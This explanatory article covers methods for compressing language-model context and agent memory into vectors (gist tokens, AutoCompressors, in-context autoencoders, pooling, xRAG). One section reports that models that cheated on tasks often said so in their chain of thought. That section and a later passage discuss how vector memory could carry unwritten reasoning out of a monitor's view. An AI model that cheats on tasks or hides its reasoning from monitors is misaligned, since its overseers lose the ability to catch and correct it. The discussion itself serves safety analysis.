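# Gist and Memory Tokens: Compressing Context and Memory for Language-Model Agents

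## What are gist and memory tokens, and why would an agent use them?

A memory token is a vector (a list of numbers) that a language model reads in place of a longer piece of text. In some designs, it is a stack of vectors, with one or more for each layer of the model. Developers train a model to turn a long prompt, document or history into a handful of memory tokens, and the same model or another one then works from them without seeing the text again. The component that produces the memory tokens is called the compressor, and the model that takes them as input is called the reader. The compression ratio is the number of text tokens divided by the number of memory tokens that replace them.

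The idea goes by several names. Gist tokens are trained by masking the model's attention so that later text can attend to the prompt only through them. An AutoCompressor passes summary vectors from one segment of a long text to the next, and an in-context autoencoder compresses a text into memory slots. Much of the early work dealt with prompts and documents. Researchers have since turned to agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps and accumulate very long histories as they go.

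### Tokens, hidden states and the cache

A language model computes on vectors rather than words. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. The vector that the model computes for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on such vectors, describes them as native to the machine, in that a single dimension of a hidden state usually matches nothing a person could name. At the top of the stack, the model converts its last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

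Memory tokens are possible because the lowest layer accepts any vector of the right length, even one that isn't the embedding of a word.

Positions in the text exchange information through attention. At each layer the model computes a query, a key and a value for every position, all of them vectors. It compares the query of the newest position with the keys of all positions so far, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

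output = softmax(q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

Here q is the query, K and V are the stacked keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. The keys and values of earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Some compressors write their memory tokens directly into this cache, layer by layer, instead of feeding them into the first layer.

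The cache takes a lot of memory to store and a lot of time to read. Its size is the product of the number of layers, the number of key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) in each layer, the length of each key, the number of tokens and the bytes per number, doubled because the cache stores both keys and values. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, needs 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens then takes up 42 gigabytes, and a million tokens take up 328 gigabytes, which is more than four of Nvidia's H100 accelerators can hold. The model must also read the entire cache to produce each new token. According to *MosaicKV* (2026), which describes a system for shrinking the cache, attention takes up 84.7% of the time between output tokens at 128,000 tokens of context, and 97.9% at a million.

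A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can refer to at once, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives a window of a million tokens for the company's flagship models. Accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens rises, which Anthropic's *Context windows* calls "context rot".

### Why an agent's history outgrows the window

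An agent works in a loop. It observes something (a user's request, the contents of a file, the output of a program), reasons about it in text, and acts, usually by calling a tool. The result of the call joins the history, and the model reads the whole history again before its next action. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, write the length of the history after t steps as

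length ≈ |q| + Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + |aᵢ| + |oᵢ|), summed over steps 1 to t

where q is the task instruction, r the reasoning, a the action, o the observation that comes back, and the bars count tokens. The last term dominates. In the web-search agent that they examined, tool outputs made up 96.7% of the context by the fourth step.

Logs from real use show the same lopsided pattern. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In a typical call, the model took in about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. When the history grew between steps, it grew by 1,700 to 1,850 tokens on average. Because every call starts from the whole history, an agent that adds 1,750 tokens a step has 175,000 in its context after a hundred steps, and has taken in nearly nine million in total. Providers reduce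 the cost by keeping the key-value cache between calls and charging roughly a tenth of the usual price for cached tokens. Even at that discount, old history accounted for 59.5% of the total cost in the *TraceLab* sessions.

Most sessions end before the context window is full, so they never need compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter stand-in so that the agent can carry on. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. Only 7.8% of them reached compaction, but those sessions accounted for 44% of all tokens.

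### Three ways to shorten a history

Suppose an agent is fixing a failing test in a software project. After a few steps, its work log is 6,000 tokens long, or about 15 pages. The log contains the user's request, an instruction not to change the database schema, the path of a configuration file, several screens of test output, and the agent's notes on what it has tried and plans to try next. The agent needs some of this for its next step, but nobody knows for certain which parts.

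The simplest response is to delete some of the text. Software can drop the oldest messages, replace old tool outputs with a short placeholder, or prune individual tokens that seem to carry little information. This keeps the remaining text word for word but loses whatever was deleted.

Another response is to have a model summarise the log in text. Anthropic says its products do this when the context window is nearly full. The application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise everything so far, replaces the conversation with that summary, and then passes the message on. Its products also keep written notes from one conversation to the next. An agent's text memory consists of such notes and summaries in ordinary language.

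Neither method is safe in general. In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran agents nearly 35,000 times under different rules for deleting and summarising. One of their models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fixed 53.0% of a set of real software issues with its full history. With old tool outputs cleared, it fixed 53.7% and used little more than half the tokens. Dropping the oldest messages reduced the rate to 44.3%, and summarising the whole history reduced it to 42.0%. On a set of command-line tasks, 11 of the 12 rules they tried on the same model lowered its success rate, by 5 to 13 percentage points. Satish and colleagues suspect that the results differ because an agent can recover lost information from the code, but not always from a terminal.

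The remaining response is to replace the log with vectors. A compressor turns the log's 6,000 tokens into 16 memory tokens, a compression ratio of 375, and the agent reads those 16 in place of the log at its next step. If each memory token fills one position in the cache of Llama-3-70B, the cache for the log shrinks from 2 gigabytes to about 5 megabytes. Whether 16 vectors can hold the information in the log is a separate question. An agent that keeps such vectors for later steps or later tasks has a vector memory. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this latent memory and calls text memory "token-level". It adds a third form, parametric memory, which is stored in the model's weights.

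The argument for memory tokens is that, as vectors, they don't have to come from the vocabulary or make sense as language, whereas even a short text summary does. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a compressor for the outputs of a search tool, aiming for the agent to choose the same next action from the memory tokens as from the full text. Across four sets of questions and two models, the agent used 70% to 89% fewer tokens, finished in 24% to 56% less time, and answered more accurately than with the uncompressed outputs. The compressor handled only tool outputs, and the agent still wrote its own reasoning as text.

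Trained compressors did less well in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The ones tested, some producing text and some vectors, needed at least 12 times as much attention computation per completed task as the paper's own method, which involves no training. That method averages groups of hidden states that the model has already processed, but leaves identifiers and numbers as ordinary text, because one wrong character in a file path can make a later action fail. The two results do not necessarily conflict. A search agent often needs a single fact from a long page, such as the name of a racing driver whose year of birth it will look up next, while an agent that operates software needs exact strings. The work log in the example contains both kinds of material.

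### Chain of thought and the monitor

The "reason in text" part of the loop matters for safety as well as performance. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. A monitor is a person, model or classifier that inspects an agent's text, actions or internal states for misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from most of the leading AI companies, describes the most common arrangement, in which an automated system reads the chain of thought along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. This works better than one might expect, because models that cheated on a task or followed malicious instructions on a website have often stated this in their reasoning, in phrases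 as plain as "Let's hack".

We can expect some of this openness because nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves upward through the layers. A high layer's results can reach a low layer at a later position only if the model writes a token and then reads it back. A sufficiently long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak and colleagues caution that the written reasoning may be incomplete, that a model can do shorter reasoning without writing anything, and that harmless-looking text can accompany harmful reasoning. In a talk, Korbak said the most worrying way monitoring could fail was probably a move to architectures that do more of their reasoning in vectors.

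Memory tokens are a smaller change than a new architecture, but they too can make an agent harder to monitor. If the agent summarizes its log in text as "schema must not change; try the config file next", a monitor can compare that summary with the log and with what the agent does afterwards. A monitor can't read the 16 vectors in the same way. They presumably carry much of what was in the log, but they might also carry something that was not, since a compressor computes them from hidden states, which can reflect guesses and intentions that were never written down. They could even pass unfinished reasoning from one step to the next, which would add to the system's opaque serial depth, the longest run of sequential computation it can do without passing through readable text. The architecture permits all this, but experiments are needed to find out whether any compressor does it.

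Being compressed, being unreadable to people, and being unmonitored are separate properties, though discussions of the subject tend to conflate them. A text summary is compressed, but anyone can read it. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex encrypt the reasoning in their session logs, so a user who opens a log cannot read it. Encryption does not summarize the reasoning, however, and whoever holds the key can recover the words. An ordinary key-value cache is also unreadable, but it holds an entry for every token, and the original text is still available.

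Whether an agent's memory is monitored depends on the people who run the system, not on the memory's form. A plain-English note is unmonitored if nobody opens the file. Sixteen vectors may be monitored fairly well if a classifier can detect signs of misbehaviour in them, or if the developer keeps the original 6,000 tokens and has a monitor read those. However, the original tokens are only the compressor's input, and the agent acts on the compressor's output.

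## How does a model learn to compress text into vectors and read them back?

A compressor learns from how well the reader can use its vectors, because nobody knows what the right 16 vectors for a 6,000-token log would be. The reader uses the vectors to predict some text (an answer, the next passage or the original itself), and the training software measures the error. Every step from the vectors to the prediction is differentiable, which means the software can calculate how a tiny change in each vector would change the error. It traces the error back through the reader into the compressor and adjusts the weights of one or both. The software can't trace the error this directly through a written summary, because a word choice can't be changed by a tiny amount.

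Earlier methods repeated this procedure for every text. *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 method that searched for the best vectors for one prompt at a time. Three methods from 2023 trained a model to produce the vectors for any text in a single pass, and most current compressors descend from them.

### Gist tokens: hiding the prompt

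*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) compresses instructions that a user applies to many inputs, such as "translate this into French". It adds one new token, the gist token, to the model's vocabulary and inserts k copies of it between the instruction and the input. The copies share one embedding, but the model computes different hidden states for them because they are at different positions.

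The method depends on the attention mask, the table that determines which positions can attend to which. The example below uses the prompt "Reply politely in formal French", two gist tokens, G1 and G2, and the input "Good morning", with each word counted as one token. Each row of the mask represents one attending position, and the dots mark the positions it can attend to.

| | Reply | politely | in | formal | French | G1 | G2 | Good | morning |
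|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | ● | | | | | | | | |
| politely | ● | ● | | | | | | | |
| in | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | |
| formal | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | | |
| French | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| G1 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| G2 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| Good | | | | | | ● | ● | ● | |
| morning | | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |

In an ordinary language model, the ten empty cells at the lower left would also have dots. Because they are empty here, information about French or politeness can reach "Good", "morning" and every word of the reply only through G1 and G2. Once the model has processed the prompt, the software can throw away the keys and values of the five words and keep those of the two gist tokens.

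The aim is for the model to answer from the gist tokens as it would have answered from the prompt. Mu and colleagues express this as a distillation objective, in which a student model imitates a teacher:

L = E over t, x of D_KL( p_LM(y | t, x) ‖ p_G(y | G(t), x) )

Here t is the prompt, x the input, y the answer and G(t) the gist tokens for t. The teacher p_LM sees the whole prompt, and the student p_G sees only the gist tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ), measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero only if the two agree. It splits into two sums:

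D_KL(p ‖ q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y) + Σ p(y) log p(y)

The second sum does not depend on the student, so training can only reduce the first, by raising the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on a collection of the teacher's answers has the same effect, so gisting needs no special loss, only a change to the mask that takes about ten lines of code. Most of the answers that Mu and colleagues used came from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, so the teacher was GPT-3 rather than the uncompressed version of the model being trained.

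They trained two models on about 130,000 examples: LLaMA-7B, which has the design described in the previous section, and FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model with a separate encoder for its input. They tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 gist tokens. The number made little difference, and ten sometimes did worse than one, so the main results use a single gist token, which gives a compression ratio of up to 26.

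Human annotators compared the answers with those of a control model that had the same fine-tuning but saw the full prompt. On a sample of only 100 instructions, LLaMA-7B with one gist token won 52.3% of the comparisons and FLAN-T5-XXL won 40.6%, where 50% would mean equal quality. The 95% confidence interval for LLaMA runs from 46.1% to 58.4%, so the test detected no loss, but the interval for FLAN-T5 ends at 46.8%, below parity. A gist token, which is one vector per layer, can evidently replace an instruction much better than the instruction's most distinctive keyword can. With ChatGPT as the judge, LLaMA won 45.8% of comparisons on human-written instructions with the gist token, 24.6% with the keyword, and 22.2% with no instruction at all.

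The gains in speed were small. Using a stored gist token took 40% fewer arithmetic operations than processing the prompt afresh, but it cut running time by only 4.2% for FLAN-T5 and 6.8% for LLaMA, because at this scale much of the time goes into moving data rather than calculating. Compared with ordinary caching of the full prompt, gisting reduced LLaMA's operations by 0.11% and its running time by 1%. The benefit was larger for storage, since 26 compressed prompts fit in the space of one uncompressed prompt.

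These prompts were very short, averaging about 20 tokens in training and 26 in the human-written test set, so the highest compression ratio means compressing a sentence or two into one token. The results don't show whether the method would work on text as long as an agent's log. Even with these short prompts, compression sometimes lost the exact wording. For example, the FLAN-T5 model answered "Culture" when told to choose from a list of news categories that included "Arts & Culture".

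### AutoCompressors: summaries that accumulate

Chevalier and colleagues designed the AutoCompressor to handle documents longer than the model's context window. It cuts a document into segments S₁, S₂ and so on, each of 1,024 to 2,048 tokens in most of the training. Fifty special summary tokens follow each segment. The model's final outputs at those 50 positions are the segment's summary vectors, written σ₁ for S₁, σ₂ for S₂ and so on. The software places these vectors in front of the next segment, and the model reads them as if they were the embeddings of 50 words.

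An earlier design, the Recurrent Memory Transformer, passed on only the latest summary, so that each one replaced the one before. An AutoCompressor keeps them all:

- The model reads S₁ and produces σ₁.
- It reads σ₁ and S₂, and produces σ₂.
- It reads σ₁, σ₂ and S₃, and produces σ₃.

The store grows by 50 vectors per segment. Information from the first segment can reach the last one directly through σ₁ or indirectly through σ₂ and σ₃, because the model can attend to the older summaries when it computes each new one.

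The training loss is the usual one for language models, with the summaries added to what the model can see:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p( xₜⁱ | x₁ⁱ … xₜ₋₁ⁱ, σ₁ … σᵢ₋₁ )

where xₜⁱ is token t of segment i and N is the total number of tokens. Nothing in the formula specifies what a summary should contain. A good summary is simply one that makes later segments easier to predict. There is no teacher, because the original model could not have read the whole document.

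To improve σ₂, the software has to trace the prediction error in S₃ back through σ₂ to the computation on S₂, and from there through σ₁ to S₁. In a long document, this chain becomes too long to fit in the accelerator's memory. Chevalier and colleagues therefore cut it after two compression steps and treat older summaries as fixed numbers. This assumes that anything worth keeping from a segment will already help predict the next one. Cutting the chain did not worsen the model's predictions, and it let them train a 2.7-billion-parameter model on sequences of 30,720 tokens with a single accelerator. The assumption may hold less well for an agent's log, where the instruction not to change the database schema could be irrelevant for the next 2,000 tokens but become crucial 50,000 tokens later.

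An AutoCompressor based on Meta's OPT-2.7B had a perplexity of 5.93 on the last 2,048 tokens of a document when it could use 150 vectors summarising the previous 6,144 tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The same base model, fine-tuned without any earlier context, scored 6.28. A version with an extended window that read the previous 2,048 tokens as plain text scored 5.94, about the same as the AutoCompressor.

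The results were less favorable with the newer Llama-2-7B. Compressing 6,144 tokens of context into 150 summary vectors lowered its AutoCompressor's perplexity from 5.40 without context to 5.07, but full attention to the same tokens reached 4.76. Full attention to only 512 tokens reached 5.06, so by this measure the 150 vectors helped about as much as 512 tokens of text, an effective compression of 3.4 times rather than the nominal 41.

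The vectors did better at in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Chevalier and colleagues compressed such examples, 750 tokens at a time, for 11 classification and question-answering tasks. On eight of them, summary vectors gave higher accuracy than 750 tokens of plain examples. On sorting news articles by topic, accuracy was 63.3% with no examples, 81.2% with 750 tokens of plain text and 87.6% with 100 summary vectors made from 1,500 tokens. However, the plain-text scores also came from the AutoCompressor, which fine-tuning had made slightly worse than the original Llama-2 at learning from plain-text examples. Adding more vectors did not reliably raise accuracy. On a set of yes-or-no questions, 50 vectors gave 70.1% and 150 gave 68.0%.

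Chevalier and colleagues concluded that summary vectors miss some information that full attention can use. They suspected that the training signal was too weak, because a model can predict most tokens quite well from the plain text just before them, so a better summary would reduce the error only a little. *UniGist* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. In a trained gist-based model, the loss was high at the start of each chunk, where the model had hardly any nearby text to rely on, and fell towards the level of full attention by the end. Most positions in a chunk therefore do little to train the compressor. *UniGist* attributes much of the gap in quality to training in chunks, and *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) calls the weakness at the start of chunks "lost by the boundary".

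### The in-context autoencoder: an untouched reader

Gist tokens and AutoCompressor summary vectors are useful only to the specially tuned models that produced them. *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to produce vectors that an unmodified model can read. The reader is an ordinary Llama model, and the compressor is the same model with a LoRA adapter.

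LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. It keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. Only B and A are trained. Here B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows. The adapter and the embeddings of the new memory tokens add about 1% to the model's parameter count.

To compress a text of up to 512 tokens, the software appends 128 memory tokens and runs the model with the adapter on. The final-layer outputs at those positions are the memory slots, m₁ to m₁₂₈. It then runs the original model, without the adapter, on the slots alone. In the first stage of training, the reader has two tasks. One is to reproduce the compressed text w₁ … w_L, after a learned marker that signals this task:

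L_AE = −Σₜ log p( wₜ | m₁ … m₁₂₈, w₁ … wₜ₋₁ ), for t from 1 to L

The other is to predict the N tokens that came after it in the original document:

L_LM = −Σⱼ log p( w_L₊ⱼ | m₁ … m₁₂₈, w_L₊₁ … w_L₊ⱼ₋₁ ), for j from 1 to N

The total is λ·L_AE + (1 − λ)·L_LM, and values of λ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. (Ge and colleagues write the losses as probabilities to maximise, which comes to the same thing.) In the second stage, instruction tuning, the reader gets the slots and a question p about the text, and the loss covers the tokens of the desired response r:

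L_FT = −Σⱼ log p( rⱼ | m₁ … m₁₂₈, p, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁ )

GPT-4 wrote the questions and responses, including 240,000 for training. In both stages, training passes the error back through the reader but updates only the compressor's weights.

Reconstruction was nearly perfect for texts of up to about 300 tokens and began to deteriorate beyond 400. At 500 tokens, a typical reconstruction still had a BLEU score above 0.98. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and identical texts score 1. The model reproduced close to 60% of the text, or about 300 tokens, before its first mistake. The mistakes were often paraphrases, such as "The experimental evidence proves" for "The results prove". With 64 or 32 slots instead of 128, quality fell at much shorter lengths. On 512 tokens of random text, the model recovered almost nothing even with 128 slots, which suggests that the compressor relies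 heavily on how predictable ordinary language is.

Reconstruction shows what the slots contain, but answering questions is closer to what an agent needs to do. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers that Llama-2-7b-chat gave from 128 slots with answers it gave from the full text of about 512 tokens. The answers from the slots won 19.6% of the comparisons, lost 45.4% and tied the rest. With 256 slots, wins and losses were equal at about 22%, but the compression ratio was only 2. Against answers from a GPT-4 summary of at most 128 tokens, answers from 128 slots won 34.1% and lost 17.6%. The 128 slots therefore led to better answers than a summary of similar length, but worse answers than the full text.

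Pretraining helped a lot. A pretrained compressor won 60.4% of comparisons with one that went straight to instruction tuning, and lost 9.5%. Combining the two pretraining losses worked modestly better than using either alone.

For longer documents, Ge and colleagues compressed each chunk separately and joined the slots end to end. This failed at first because the model hadn't been trained on joined slots, but it worked once they added some examples to the training data. Using 2,048 slots to stand for 8,192 tokens then gave about the same perplexity as 4,096 tokens of plain text. The compressor's only input is the text of the current chunk, so older slots don't influence newer ones.

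### What each method stores

| | Gist tokens | AutoCompressor | In-context autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored for each memory token | Keys and values at every layer | One vector, from the last layer | One vector, from the last layer |
| Parts trained | The whole model, which is both compressor and reader | The whole model (OPT), or adapters and summary-token embeddings (Llama-2) | An adapter and memory-token embeddings in the compressor; the reader stays fixed |
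| Loss | Prediction of a teacher's answers | Prediction of every segment, given earlier summaries | Reconstruction and continuation, then prediction of responses |
| New memory computed from old memory? | No | Yes | No |

Compression ratios are hard to compare because a gist token and a memory slot each count as one memory token but differ in size, as the top row of the table shows. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A gist token consists of a key and a value at each layer, or 262,144 numbers, which is 64 times as many as the 4,096 in a memory slot.

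The difference matters most on disk. Chevalier and colleagues calculated that storing 10 billion tokens as vectors, with 50 vectors for every 512 tokens, would take 5 terabytes, while storing the keys and values of every token would take 3,276 terabytes. But once a reader loads a memory slot, it has to compute keys and values for the slot at every layer, so the slot then takes up as much of the cache as any other token.

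*DODO* (Qin, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) scores the tokens already in the text instead of appending special ones. It keeps the hidden states of the highest-scoring tokens at every layer and discards the rest. Most of the kept tokens are punctuation marks and conjunctions, whose hidden states seem to sum up the clause before them. At a compression ratio of 20, the model reconstructed texts with a BLEU score of 98%, and it clearly outperformed the in-context autoencoder on long inputs. But the ratio counts only tokens, so it understates how much DODO stores. For a text of 500 tokens, DODO keeps 25 tokens, while the autoencoder uses 128 slots. Storing those 25 tokens at 32 layers takes 800 vectors, about six times as many as the autoencoder stores.

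### What later work has kept and replaced

The basic arrangement is still in use. *FlexComp* (2026) describes a line of work, from gist tokens to methods of 2026, in which a fixed language model reads a small number of continuous memory tokens. It adds a single compressor that can handle many compression ratios. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls the in-context autoencoder's split between compressor and reader a widely adopted pattern. Several successors to the in-context autoencoder, including *UniGist*, have gone back to passing on keys and values from every layer, as gist tokens do, because these carry more information than one final vector.

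The special tokens themselves have worked less well. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (Petrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2025) tested gist tokens on passages averaging from 163 to 3,475 tokens. The paper confirmed that gisting works on short instructions but found that it did badly on the passages, even at a compression ratio of 1, where there were as many gist tokens as text tokens and the model only needed to copy. The paper also tested average pooling, which replaces each group of neighbouring activations with their mean and requires no learning in the compression step. On DROP, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages of about 300 tokens, the larger of the two models tested answered 12.2% of questions wrongly with the full passage and 65.6% with no passage. At a ratio of 2, it answered 60.6% wrongly with gist tokens and 29.6% with average pooling.

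Petrov and colleagues traced the failure to three causes. One is that gist tokens delay information by a layer. They gather the results of layer i during layer i+1, so the question can't use them until layer i+2, whereas in a normal model it could use them at layer i+1. Correcting this alone helped only marginally. Another cause is that the same weights have to both compress and answer. Giving each task its own weights further improved results on most of the datasets.

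The remaining cause is that attention spreads out as the text gets longer. If all the match scores between a query and the keys lie between −B and B, the softmax can't give any one of n positions a weight above e^(2B)/n. In a long enough text, a gist token can't single out the few words that it should copy or average. GistPool therefore spaces the gist tokens evenly through the text and lets each one attend only to the stretch just before it. With all three corrections, it reduced wrong answers on DROP to 16.6%.

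Feldman and Artzi (2025), in *No Mean Feat*, reached a similar view of pooling from a different design, with a separate compressor and one vector per memory token. For a compression ratio r, the compressor computes final hidden states h₁ to h_L for the text, and the k-th memory token is the mean of the k-th block of r states:

zₖ = (1/|Sₖ|) Σ hᵢ, summed over the positions i in block Sₖ

Each hidden state already reflects the words around it, and training adjusts the compressor so that the averages of these states are useful to the model that reads them. Feldman and Artzi use the distillation objective of Mu and colleagues as the loss, but they compute the divergence at every token of the answer instead of relying on sampled answers.

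They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 74.3 with the full text and 23.1 with no text. At a compression ratio of 4, mean pooling scored 71.7 and ordinary compression tokens, the kind the in-context autoencoder uses, scored 67.0. At a ratio of 16, the scores were 63.9 and 56.2. At 128, the two methods scored almost the same, and both had lost about half of the improvement that the full text gave over no text.

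The largest comparison so far also favours pooling. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained many variants from scratch on 38 billion tokens each, at a compression ratio of 16. Mean pooling did at least as well as special tokens. They then trained a compressor with 0.6 billion parameters and a reader with 4 billion on nearly 400 billion tokens, far more than any 2023 method had used.

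The two studies of pooling disagree about whether the compressor's attention should run in both directions, so that the vectors for early words can draw on later ones. Feldman and Artzi consider this critical, but Li and colleagues found consistently lower loss with ordinary causal attention, which excludes later words. Li and colleagues' experiment is the more direct test, because it changes only the mask. In Feldman and Artzi's main results, the mask varies only between two kinds of compression token, and mean pooling always uses attention in both directions. But the question remains open, because Feldman and Artzi measured answers to questions, while much of the evidence from Li and colleagues is training loss.

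Researchers also disagree about whether to train the reader. In early experiments, Li and colleagues found that a fixed reader, or one with only a LoRA adapter, did substantially worse than a fully trained one. They therefore train everything, but in stages: first a small network that connects the two models, then the compressor, and finally the reader as well. Training all the parts together from the start damaged the models, because the reader had never been trained on compressed inputs.

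Training the reader can make it worse at reading uncompressed text. With compression switched off, the reader from the 16-fold model scored 89.1 on a retrieval test with 16,000 tokens of context, compared with 93.5 for the original model. On LongBench, another long-context test, the 4-fold model scored higher than the original did with the full text, but its reader also beat the original when both read plain text, so the extra training probably accounts for some of the gain. Keeping the reader fixed avoids these changes and lets a provider serve one model for both compressed and uncompressed requests, which may be why newer work such as *FlexComp* still does so.

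The autoencoder's combination of losses has held up better. Li and colleagues first trained on reconstruction alone. The model learned to reproduce texts almost perfectly but could do nothing else with the memory tokens, even when they kept the reader fixed. When they trained only on predicting later text, the model could use the memory tokens for many tasks but was unreliable on exact strings. They settled on a mixture in which reconstruction made up about 17% of the pretraining data. Not everyone agrees that reconstruction is necessary, and Ye and colleagues cite SAC, a 2026 method that does without it.

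Ye and colleagues also examined how an in-context autoencoder fills its slots. Each slot distributes its attention independently of the others, so many slots can gather the same words. This largely happened, as the attention patterns of different slots were highly correlated and parts of the text got little attention from any slot. When Ye and colleagues built memory tokens from a single layer of the model, the last layer, which the autoencoder uses, gave the worst results. That layer is closest to predicting the next word and has lost much of the detail from earlier layers. Li and colleagues also read from the last layer and got good results, but they train the whole compressor for this purpose, which may avoid the problem.

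Their replacement for the tuned compressor is a fixed language model with a small trained module on top. For each token, the module blends the hidden states from all layers. It then decides how much each token t contributes to each slot k by solving an optimal transport problem, the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest cost:

minimise Σ Πₜₖ (1 − Uₜₖ), subject to Σₖ Πₜₖ = ρₜ for every token and Σₜ Πₜₖ = 1/K for every slot

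Πₜₖ is the amount that goes from token t to slot k, Uₜₖ measures how well the two match, ρₜ is the importance that the module assigns to the token, and K is the number of slots. Since every slot receives the same total and each token has a fixed amount to distribute, the slots can't all draw on the same few words. With the small model Llama-3.2-1B and a compression ratio of 4, this method reached an average F1 of 66.6 on six question sets, compared with 56.2 for the in-context autoencoder and 66.7 for a tuned model with the full text.

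Mean pooling divides the work among memory tokens in much the same way, but more crudely, by giving each token its own block of text. GistPool and *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (2026) divide it with a mask. The latter attributes the difficulty of training earlier compressors to requiring every memory token to draw on the entire text.

Unlike the AutoCompressor, these pooling designs don't compute new summaries from old ones. Li and colleagues cut a text into windows of 1,024 tokens and compress each one separately, so an accelerator can process many windows at once. Each vector therefore comes from a known passage, whereas an AutoCompressor's tenth summary may contain material that reached it only through the previous nine, which makes that material harder for an overseer to trace. Li and colleagues also compress the model's own reasoning this way. As the model writes, the compressor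 replaces each block of 512 older tokens with 32 vectors computed from the text itself, not from earlier vectors. However, the model had those earlier vectors in its context when it wrote the text.

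## How can a retrieved document be reduced to one or a few vectors?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then answers using both those passages and what it learned in training.

*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) divides retrieval-augmented generation into four stages: cutting documents into chunks, computing an embedding for each chunk, ranking the chunks against the question, and generating an answer from the best ones. Here, an embedding is one vector for a whole chunk rather than for one token, and the search finds chunks whose vectors are close to the question's. Several methods change the step after the search by giving the model that generates the answer one or more vectors in place of the chunk's text. Most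 of these methods compute the vectors before anyone asks the question.

### xRAG: one vector per document

The simplest design reuses the vector that the search engine already has. Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xRAG*, take the document's embedding E and pass it through a small network W, called a projector, which turns it into a vector of the kind that the reader accepts as input. For a document D and a question q, the two kinds of input are:

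- ordinary retrieval: Emb(D), Emb(q), with length |D| + |q|
- xRAG: W(E), Emb(q), with length 1 + |q|

Emb stands for the reader's own token embeddings. Training changes only the projector and leaves the search engine's embedding model and the reader frozen. The projector has two layers and adds 0.46% to the parameter count of Mistral-7B, the smaller of the two readers tested.

The projector's training has two stages. In the first, the reader gets the projected vector with an instruction to restate the background text, and has to produce the document d₁, d₂ and so on:

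L₁ = −Σᵢ log p( dᵢ | W(E), instruction, d₁ … dᵢ₋₁ )

This resembles the reconstruction task of the in-context autoencoder, except that training can't change E. If the search engine's embedding leaves out a date, no projector can put it back. The second stage uses about 955,000 examples from question answering, reading comprehension and summarisation, and adds a distillation term in which the teacher is the same reader with the full text:

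L₂ = −Σⱼ log p( aⱼ | W(E), q, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁ ) + α·D_KL( p(a | D, q) ‖ p(a | W(E), q) )

Here a is the answer, and α was set to 2. Neither training stage helps much alone. On four sets of questions, Mistral-7B averaged about 37% with no document and 44.6% with the fully trained projector, but 39.0% when the first stage was skipped and 37.9% when the second was.

Cheng and colleagues searched 37 million Wikipedia passages and gave the language model the top result for each question, on average 175 tokens long. Across six tasks, Mistral-7B averaged 36.5 with no document, 43.6 with the text and 42.5 with the single vector. The larger Mixtral-8x7B scored 42.8, 46.2 and 46.9, respectively. Replacing the document with its most distinctive keyword, also about one token long, gave Mistral-7B only 37.5. The vector cut Mistral-7B's arithmetic operations by a factor of 3.5, but its running time by a factor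 of only 1.6.

The averages don't show a weakness in reasoning. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, Mistral-7B scored almost the same with the vector (65.8) as with the text (65.9). On HotpotQA, where the answer depends on combining facts, it scored 34.1 with the vector and 38.8 with the text.

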